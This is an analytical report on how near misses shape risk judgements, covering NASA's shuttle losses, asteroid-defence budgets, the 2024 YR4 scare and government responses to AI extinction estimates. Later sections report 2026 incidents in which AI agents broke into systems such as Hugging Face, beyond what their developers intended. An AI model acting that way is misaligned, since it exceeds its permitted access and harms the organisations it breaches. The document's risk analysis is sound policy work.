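Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about an earlier near miss were more likely to choose a risky option. They considered whether a lower estimate of the probability of failure explained this, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate. A lower estimate could be reasonable, because someone who has no idea how often a cracked part fails should become a little less worried each time one holds. But if people feel safer without changing their estimate, a briefing that gives an official the correct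 probability may not undo the effect, because the official may already accept the figure and still feel that the danger has passed.

### When a near miss reassures and when it alarms

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. When a hurricane weakens just before landfall, some may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes, and others that only luck saved it. Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it as a sign of strength and "vulnerable" when they take it as a sign of weakness. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of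 expertise, and in decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

Visible damage often seems to determine whether a near miss leads people to protect themselves. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who heard about an earlier hurricane that had caused no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard about a near miss with obvious harm or about no near miss at all. The first group was more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices, but no more inclined to take risks.

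Evidence that harmless escapes reassure people is therefore stronger than evidence that frightening ones make them more careful than before. An alarming near miss might only remove the false reassurance. An official who wants staff to learn from a close call has to explain what would have happened with slightly worse luck, since staff who are told only that there was "no damage" may be less careful than if they had received no report.

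Officials are sometimes right to be reassured by a near miss. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* warns that airlines may become overconfident if they treat averted collisions as proof that their safety systems work. But the system did work on that occasion if an alarm sounded and the pilots turned away in time, though not if the planes merely happened to be at different heights. Investigators can often find out which happened, and this is more useful to an official than knowing that there was no crash.

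Dillon thinks near misses mostly change how dangerous an event seems to people rather than how likely they think it is. Similarly, in the insurance experiments, worry had more effect than probability judgments on what people would pay. Dillon also notes that researchers do not yet know which interpretation prevails in a group when some members have had a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one. This gap is important because officials seldom decide alone.

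### Challenger

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before *Challenger* exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to Price, NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

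Twenty-four shuttle flights without a loss were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk. If the chance of losing a shuttle is p on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. This is 99.98% if p is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, and 79% if p is 1 in 100, so the record favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. Somebody who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after the 24th. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights before the record favoured the managers' figure by 20 to 1.

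A single loss is far more informative, because it is 1,000 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at a risk of 1 in 100,000. The loss of the 25th launch therefore outweighed all the evidence from the previous 24. Officials who wait for the record to settle such a dispute will get most of their evidence from the disaster itself.

NASA had better evidence than the count of safe flights. The explosion began when the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, failed. According to Motherboard, managers had known since 1977 that the seals performed poorly in the cold, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches, though the damage had not been catastrophic. If, for illustration, one launch in five damaged a seal, a total risk of 1 in 100,000 would require that no more than 1 damaged seal in 20,000 led to disaster. A handful of damaged seals that happened to hold could not justify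 that much confidence. Managers who counted those launches as plain successes would have missed the best evidence against their own figure.

The average risk also did not apply to that morning's launch, because the forecast was for temperatures below freezing and flights in milder weather revealed little about how the seals would behave. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a possible catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued against it for hours, and their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

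The managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule, as that remark shows, so false comfort from earlier flights probably explains only part of the decision. *Challenger* is also well known partly because the warning came true. To judge how much weight such warnings generally deserve, one would need to know how often engineers objected to launches that then went well.

### Columbia and what managers can change

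NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, when *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth after a piece of foam had struck it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had hit shuttles on at least seven earlier launches, and that each shuttle survived by good fortune. Even if one strike in ten were fatal, seven harmless strikes in a row would happen 48% of the time. The earlier strikes were therefore strong evidence that foam kept coming loose, but they did little to show that it was safe.

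The official investigation blamed NASA's conflicting goals of cost, schedule and safety. Dillon, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and other researchers tested whether priorities like these affect what staff notice. They examined records of problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise near misses when NASA's leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

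Other changes at NASA over those 20 years may explain some of this, since the researchers could not assign leaders' priorities at random. But the result suggests that people can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a near miss. It also suggests that a fall in reported near misses can be a bad sign. An official may conclude that the work has become safer when staff have stopped recognising close calls or no longer think anybody wants to hear about them.

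### When a failure would leave nobody to record it

People can count lost shuttles because others are still alive after each accident. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will see a past without it, however high the risk was. That record therefore can't favour an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 over one of 1 in 100. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider.

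Even someone who rejects this reasoning and treats survival as ordinary evidence would learn very little from it about a new technology. The 3% forecast for AI, spread evenly to 2100, is an annual risk of 0.04%. Ten years without extinction are 99.6% likely at that risk and 90% likely at an annual risk of 1%, so surviving them would favour the lower figure by just 1.1 to 1. Survival would be even weaker evidence if the systems in use during those years could not have caused extinction.

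Smaller accidents and near misses leave survivors who can study them. These events can show whether safeguards fail and how people respond when they do, though they can't directly reveal the probability of extinction. They are therefore much more useful as evidence than the fact that no final catastrophe has happened.

### The AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, caused several security breaches, including a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official could take these incidents as proof that people can contain the damage, since none was a catastrophe, or as a warning that agents will do things their developers did not intend.

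The right interpretation depends partly on why the damage stopped. If a safeguard detected an agent and shut it down, the incident is some evidence that safeguards work. If the agent stopped because it had finished what it was doing, people were lucky. Even a series of contained breaches would not be very reassuring. If each breach had a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, people would still have a 35% chance of containing ten in a row. Success in containing one generation of agents may also reveal little about whether people could contain a more capable one, just as launches in mild weather revealed little about the risk of launching in freezing weather.

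In a US Senate speech in December, Bernie Sanders said that breaches by "rogue" agents, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure (Common Dreams, 2026). Treating the breaches as a warning is, in Dillon's terms, a vulnerable interpretation, and it fits her finding that visible harm makes people less likely to feel reassured.

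But Sanders had already introduced a bill to ban AI systems that surpass human abilities, so the incidents may only have confirmed what he believed. People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of strength or weakness. Participants' answers helped predict how they would respond to a near-disaster scenario.

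The speech also followed an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that humans could lose control of the technology. That precaution is costly, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech. But Amodei is not a public official, and his fear of losing control of future systems may not have come from the breaches. A change of policy by officials who had previously thought the danger negligible would be better evidence that they learned from the breaches, particularly if they had investigated how close each one came to doing more harm.

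## Why governments paid for defence against asteroids

Asteroids a kilometre across strike the Earth about once every 700,000 years, so no official has lived through such an impact. An official who judged the danger by experience alone would spend nothing on it. Yet NASA (2025) asked for $304.2 million in fiscal year 2026 for planetary defence, which means finding dangerous asteroids and comets and learning how to deflect them. Governments spend far less on preparing for the global effects of huge volcanic eruptions, which are much more likely. The history of the asteroid defence budget doesn't support the idea that officials calculated an expected loss and acted on it.

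### From $4 million a year to $300 million

In 1990 Congress told NASA to study the danger from asteroids, and in 1992 the resulting Spaceguard report proposed an international network of six telescopes to search for large ones. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. A House bill that year called for a survey of asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 1998, the year the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of asteroids that size within ten years. It spent about $4 million a year on the search, roughly a third of what its headquarters spent on staff travel.

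In 2005, a year after the 340-metre asteroid Apophis had briefly seemed to have a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth, Congress gave NASA a harder goal, which was to find 90% of asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across by 2020. Congress provided no money for this, so the survey made little headway for years (Dreier, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45% of these objects by April 2025 (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025).

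The budget for asteroid defence first increased substantially in 2010, when NASA requested $20.4 million, and again in 2013, when it requested $40 million. By 2019 the budget had reached about $150 million, mostly to build the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. The collision changed Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid and showed for the first time that people could deflect an asteroid.

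Most of the money now goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of asteroids too dark or too close to the Sun for ground telescopes to see. Funding shortages delayed it and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA (2026) says the sunshade was ready in October 2026 and plans to launch the telescope between September 2027 and June 2028. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026 (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*), and the House proposed at least $283.7 million for 2027 (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). In mid-November 2026, The Planetary Society expected no final figure until the new Congress (*The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, 2026).

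The high spending may not last. In its 2026 budget request, NASA projected that spending on planetary defence would fall to $81 million in 2028, once it had paid to build NEO Surveyor. The increase seems to reflect the cost of building two spacecraft more than a lasting decision about how much protection is warranted.

### How often asteroids strike

Astronomers can only roughly estimate how often asteroids of each size strike, and estimates of how many people each would kill are even rougher. The death tolls below are assumptions for illustration. Those for the two smaller sizes take into account that most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated land.

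| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Assumed deaths per impact | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,000 years | 10,000 | 10 |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | 100,000 | 5 |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 1 billion | About 1,400 |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 8 billion | 80 |

On these figures, impacts would kill about 1,500 people a year on average, and kilometre-sized asteroids would account for more than 90% of the deaths. Posner's frequency for even larger asteroids, 1 in 250,000 a year, would make the total higher. It therefore made sense for the first survey to target kilometre-sized asteroids. According to Dagle's *NASA’s Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, astronomers had located nearly all of the roughly 1,000 asteroids of this size by 2010, and none of the known ones will hit the Earth in the next century.

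Finding these asteroids lowered the estimated risk, even though nobody had deflected one. If astronomers have found 95% of the kilometre-sized asteroids and know that those will miss Earth this century, only the other 5% still pose a danger in that period. Expected deaths from asteroids of this size then fall from about 1,400 a year to about 70. Comets remain a threat because they can arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

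The survey was worth paying for because it might have found an asteroid that would hit Earth. Finding that the asteroids would miss did not itself save anyone. Such impacts happen about once every 700,000 years, so the chance of one within a century was about 1 in 7,000. Suppose the survey would find 95% of such asteroids, and governments would then have an even chance of deflecting a dangerous one. With each life valued at $13 million, a survey that cost $50 million was worth buying if the chance of an impact within the century was above about 1 in 120 million. The chance was about 17,000 times higher than that. The calculation leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which governments would have to pay only if they found one on course to hit.

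NEO Surveyor is harder to justify by the asteroids it is mainly meant to find. If it raised the share of 140-metre asteroids found from 45% to 90%, and governments again had an even chance of preventing an impact, it would prevent about 110 expected deaths over a century. That is about $14 million per life, so the benefits would roughly equal the cost. If the telescope also found half of the kilometre-sized asteroids that remain undiscovered, the cost would fall to less than $1 million per life.

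NASA spent about $4 million a year when the expected loss was highest, and requested about 75 times as much after the first survey had removed most of it. A government that calculated expected losses might well have funded both the survey and the later work, but it would have had no reason to neglect the survey for so long.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, officials received a warning that an asteroid, 2024 YR4, might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers calculated a probability close to the 3% forecast for AI. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024.

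| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate passes 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers send a formal warning to the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halve the estimate |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The estimate falls below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | Astronomers send the all-clear |

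The International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observatories and space agencies, issued the warning. The network must tell the UN about any object larger than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. Its *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and said the blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The 2024 YR4 warning was the first such warning the network had sent, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's rules set the same thresholds for notifying the White House, Congress and other parts of the US government.

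International guidelines also set thresholds for doing more than sending a warning. Space agencies should start planning possible missions if an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The probability for 2024 YR4 was high enough, but nobody yet knew whether the asteroid was larger than 50 metres. Countries should start preparing on the ground if an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years. The probability for 2024 YR4 never came close to 10%.

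Fixed thresholds prevent officials from deciding, once they have a warning, that the impact is too unlikely to pass it on. But a single 1% threshold for everything larger than 10 metres does not account for how much damage an impact would do. A 1.1% chance of being hit by a 12-metre rock triggers a formal warning, while a 0.9% chance of being hit by a ten-kilometre asteroid does not, although the second is a far greater danger. In practice, astronomers would be very unlikely to keep the larger asteroid secret, since NASA publishes its list of possible impacts.

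The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999 to explain such dangers to the public, does account for an asteroid's size. It combines the probability of a collision with its energy to give a level from 0 to 10. Level 0 means no real hazard, and level 1 means a routine discovery. Levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, levels 5 to 7 are serious but uncertain threats, and levels 8 to 10 are certain collisions with local, regional or global effects. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision causing local destruction. Only Apophis has been rated higher, at level 4.

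The Torino scale is too coarse for deciding how much to spend. An asteroid that could cause only local destruction would stay at level 3 whether its chance of impact was 3% or 50%, then jump to level 8 once a collision was certain. An official who read only the level could not tell 3% from 50%, so agencies need to publish the percentage as well.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

Astronomers can't measure a new asteroid's path exactly, so they calculate a range of places where it might be when it passes. Suppose the range is a line a million kilometres long that crosses the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, because the Earth covers a larger share of the line.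 If later observations shorten the line until it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

A rising estimate of the chance of impact is therefore normal for an asteroid that will miss. Sky at Night Magazine reported that the European Space Agency (ESA) explained this in January 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network said at the outset that the estimate might climb to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall below 1%.

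A sound estimate of the chance of impact should, on average, neither rise nor fall, because astronomers who expected it to rise on average should have raised it already. Suppose an estimate of 1.3% will gradually either climb to 3.1% or fall to zero. The chance of reaching 3.1% must then be about 42%, because 42% of 3.1% is 1.3%. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching 20% was about 6.5%. The estimate was quite likely to double, so anyone who concluded from a doubling that it would keep rising would have been overreacting.

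The 3.1% estimate already allowed for a likely fall to zero, since it meant that about 97 in 100 such asteroids would miss. An official who knew that such estimates usually fall to zero might overlook this and make the opposite mistake of ignoring the figure. The all-clear didn't show that the warning was wrong.

The agencies avoided both errors. They published each estimate, arranged more observations and did not recommend anything expensive. They could wait because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few weeks of observations were likely to settle the question. The same 3.1% chance would have required a very different response if the asteroid had been due in a month.

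By June 2025 the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon instead, which might have endangered satellites (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Astronomers had not expected to see it again until 2028, but they found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out the collision and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. The latest analysis (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*) puts its diameter at about 61 metres and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

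### What made the money available

Writers have offered several reasons why governments pay for asteroid defence. The probability can be calculated, films and real events make the danger vivid, the work is cheap, no industry opposes it, an agency wants to do it, and the task is well defined. These reasons may all have helped, but some explain the timing of the budget better than others.

Astronomers could calculate the probability of an impact by the early 1990s, which made the danger credible, but NASA spent almost nothing on defence for nearly two decades afterwards. The survey's low cost explains why it could start without a political fight, but not why NASA later spent far more.

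Vivid events seem to have led to laws and goals more reliably than to funding. The Jupiter collision came just before the call for a survey of large asteroids, and the Apophis scare just before the 2005 law, but the budget stayed at about $4 million. In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA asked to double its asteroid budget two months later, but the explosion may not have been the reason. The request tied the money to a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and NASA first had to find a suitable one.

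The increase in 2010 also came partly because the Obama administration had just cancelled a programme to return people to the Moon, and asteroids were a possible new destination for astronauts. DART was attractive because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new planetary mission to keep its skilled staff employed. Congress began funding the project before NASA had asked for the money, probably because Maryland's members supported it.

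About three months after the scare over the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, the White House proposed cancelling a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in 2029. Congress gave NEO Surveyor 13% more than the White House had requested. But figures from The Planetary Society imply that Congress gave planetary science as a whole 34% more than requested, so the extra money for NEO Surveyor is poor evidence of alarm about asteroids.

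The timing best fits the view that planetary defence grew when it helped NASA and its supporters do something else they wanted. NEO Surveyor, which offered no such help, repeatedly lost funding competitions to purely scientific missions and advanced only after planetary defence had its own budget. Even in May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office had just one full-time civil servant, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. However, this evidence comes from only a few budget decisions, and officials who cared about the asteroid threat itself might have mentioned astronauts to persuade their superiors.

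Having a measurable goal also helped, though its effect was slower. Congress could see that NASA had found less than half of the asteroids 140 metres or larger, and in 2022 it told NASA to prioritise NEO Surveyor and report every year until it had found 90% of them. Congress could not have tracked progress in the same way towards a goal such as "improve international cooperation".

### The comparison with volcanoes

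Large volcanic eruptions help to separate these explanations. *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022) uses evidence from ice cores to put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater this century at 1 in 6, or about 1 in 550 a year. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, cooled the climate enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. Cassidy and Mani say that such eruptions are hundreds of times more likely than asteroid and comet impacts with comparable effects on the climate. NASA spent about $325 million on DART alone, but according to the paper, no coordinated programme exists to limit the global effects of large eruptions.

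A magnitude 7 volcanic eruption would probably kill far fewer people than a kilometre-sized asteroid. But if it killed a million, mostly through failed harvests, the expected loss from such eruptions would be about 1,800 deaths a year. That is more than the expected loss from asteroids before anyone had searched for them, and roughly 20 times the expected loss that remains after the searches.

Volcanoes share several of the supposed advantages of asteroids. Scientists can estimate how often large eruptions happen, no industry profits from them, and better monitoring would be cheap compared with a spacecraft. Volcanoes are also vivid. Hollywood released *Dante's Peak* and *Volcano* in 1997, a year before its two asteroid films, and real eruptions kill people far more often than asteroids do. None of these advantages can have been enough to secure large budgets.

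Volcanoes have no agency like NASA that would gain a new mission from the work, and no task that someone could finish. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and predict their paths for a century, but nobody can declare a volcano harmless for the next hundred years or show, as NASA did with DART, that people can prevent the disaster. Spending on volcanoes might therefore remove a smaller share of the risk per dollar, which would partly justify the difference in spending. But monitoring and food reserves could still save many lives, so the right amount is unlikely to be so much smaller.

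### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The 3% forecast for AI and the 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4 are almost the same, but astronomers could show a sceptic how they had calculated theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* draws this contrast, and adds that astronomers can gather evidence that changes people's minds, whereas little evidence can do so for AI. A few nights of observations cut the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth from 3.1% to 0.004%, but four months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few forecasts. A government would therefore be wrong to expect the AI estimate to settle at 0% or 100% if it waits.

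The lack of a calculable probability for AI catastrophe may matter less for funding than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with asteroids suggests, because being able to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact did not bring in much money. It matters more for restrictions on AI, which would cost some companies money, whereas building a NASA telescope puts nobody out of business. AI safety research is much more like the asteroid survey, since it can start cheaply and an agency or laboratory may want the work for its own reasons.

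Decades of films about hostile machines, and now real security breaches, have made the danger from AI vivid enough. A defined task is the hardest condition to meet. A government could count how many AI systems it had tested, but testing 90% of them would not remove 90% of the danger, because a system that passes its tests could still behave differently later.

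## How governments have responded to estimates of AI extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no probability or recommended measures, so governments could not use it to decide how much to spend. Officials have since heard many estimates. Some have founded institutes or drafted bans, and others have dismissed the risk.

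### From the 2023 statement to 2025

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued that the consequences would be extremely serious if it did. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, having already put £100 million into a taskforce on the subject, and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

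Sunak was paying for work on AI risk while telling the public not to worry, so he wasn't treating the risk as zero. The spending made sense even if extinction was very unlikely. Suppose £100 million, about $120 million at the time, removed a thousandth of the risk that everyone in Britain would die. With 68 million lives valued at $13 million each, the spending was worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above about 1 in 7,000. Sunak never named a probability, so nobody can tell whether he would have spent more if he had thought the risk was 10% instead of 1%.

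The United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, which said that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions problems with controlling them.

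In December 2023 the US Senate held a closed forum on AI "doomsday scenarios". The hosts asked participants for their p(doom), their estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The answers had little visible effect on the roadmap that four senators published the following May, which urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees.

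Governments' interest then declined. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring some AI developers to report their safety tests to the government. The next month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. Republicans in Congress spent much of the year debating a ban on state AI laws, as Bowden recounts in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. Yet experts' median estimate in AI Impacts' survey had doubled between 2023 and December 2024.

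### The week of Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Hubinger, who estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

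Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate cover different periods, and only Hubinger gave a probability. Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030 if it is spread evenly. A member of Congress who wanted to weigh the danger against the cost of a law therefore had only one number to use, and it was a single employee's judgement, much higher than most published estimates.

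Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into every AI system, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Greg Landsman said the problem, unlike the national debt, was "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted regulation. But the Republican leaders who controlled the House showed no urgency. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027.

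The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That is a reasonable response to someone who often predicts disaster, but an official who applied it to everyone would trust a warning less the worse the danger was. The lawmaker nevertheless supported a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI in depth, much as Kunreuther and Pauly's homeowner decides that floods aren't worth the time to research.

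On 10 September, a reporter in Dallas asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any." He said he was concerned about not winning AI, which would put the country "in a very bad position", and added that the country was leading China by about a year (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026).

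Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also dismissed the warnings. He told a defence conference that they amounted to a fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He thought that competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. Michael had other reasons to distrust a warning from Anthropic's staff. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael was moving the last of the department's classified AI work to other suppliers. This dispute doesn't make him wrong, but he didn't offer an estimate of his own that anyone could check.

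Some Republicans disagreed with the president. The Indian Express reports that Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and that the Florida representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Johnson to call a special session. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, demanded that OpenAI explain how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their statements show that they are concerned about AI, but not that they accept Hubinger's 10%. A law on "catastrophic risks" might be aimed at a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars, which is much more likely than extinction and easier for a sceptic to believe in.

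*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission called for global rules in the same week, ahead of a meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The Commission's president had quoted the extinction statement three years earlier, so Coxon almost certainly did not introduce the Commission to the idea. The American government, by contrast, pressed the G20 countries that month to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

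### The ban bill

The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be forced to dissolve, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

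Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Someone who believes that can support a ban without careful calculation. For people with lower estimates, the case for a ban depends on its drawbacks and how much of the risk it would remove.

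If a ban cost the United States $1 trillion a year in lost output and halved the risk, it would break even at an annual risk of about 0.047%, counting only American lives at $13 million each. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly, is more than 1% a year, so he should support the ban. The tournament experts' 3% forecast comes to about 0.04% a year, just below the break-even level, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about a ninth of the break-even level. But if developers in other countries carried on and the ban removed only 1% of the risk, it would break even at 2.3% a year, and even someone who shared Hubinger's view would have a reason to vote against it.

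Sanders and Casar seem aware that a US ban alone would remove only part of the risk. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. If these efforts succeeded, the ban would remove more of the risk. But Congress has the least control over this part of the plan, because it can order American diplomats to negotiate but can't make China agree.

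Press accounts differ on whether the bill came before or after Coxon's post. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the date as 3 September, five days before the post. The Los Angeles Times reports that Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and Solender quotes a post Sanders made between those dates, saying they would introduce it "soon". The later date is more likely, and MeriTalk may have dropped a digit. But MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the agent breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so Coxon's post was probably not the only cause.

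### Narrower laws, a voluntary accord and talks with China

Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were still writing a more modest bill in September. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Thune had said in July, well before Coxon resigned, that the bill would address "catastrophic risks". In the same month, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. California went further on 9 September and, with OpenAI's support, enacted the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products.

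An audit costs far less than a ban, so it has a much lower break-even probability. An official who thinks extinction very unlikely could still support audits to prevent theft or cyberattacks, so a vote for audits is weak evidence of how likely a lawmaker thinks extinction is.

Trump's government preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a process through which developers could share models with the government before release, and in September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, as ExecutiveGov reports in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with him that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed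 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States had announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help stop either country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't commit either to slowing AI development.

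China had reacted with hostility when Amodei proposed a slowdown that month. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This complaint is about who would benefit from a slowdown, and it does not show whether Chinese officials think AI could cause extinction. They had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted these limits so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

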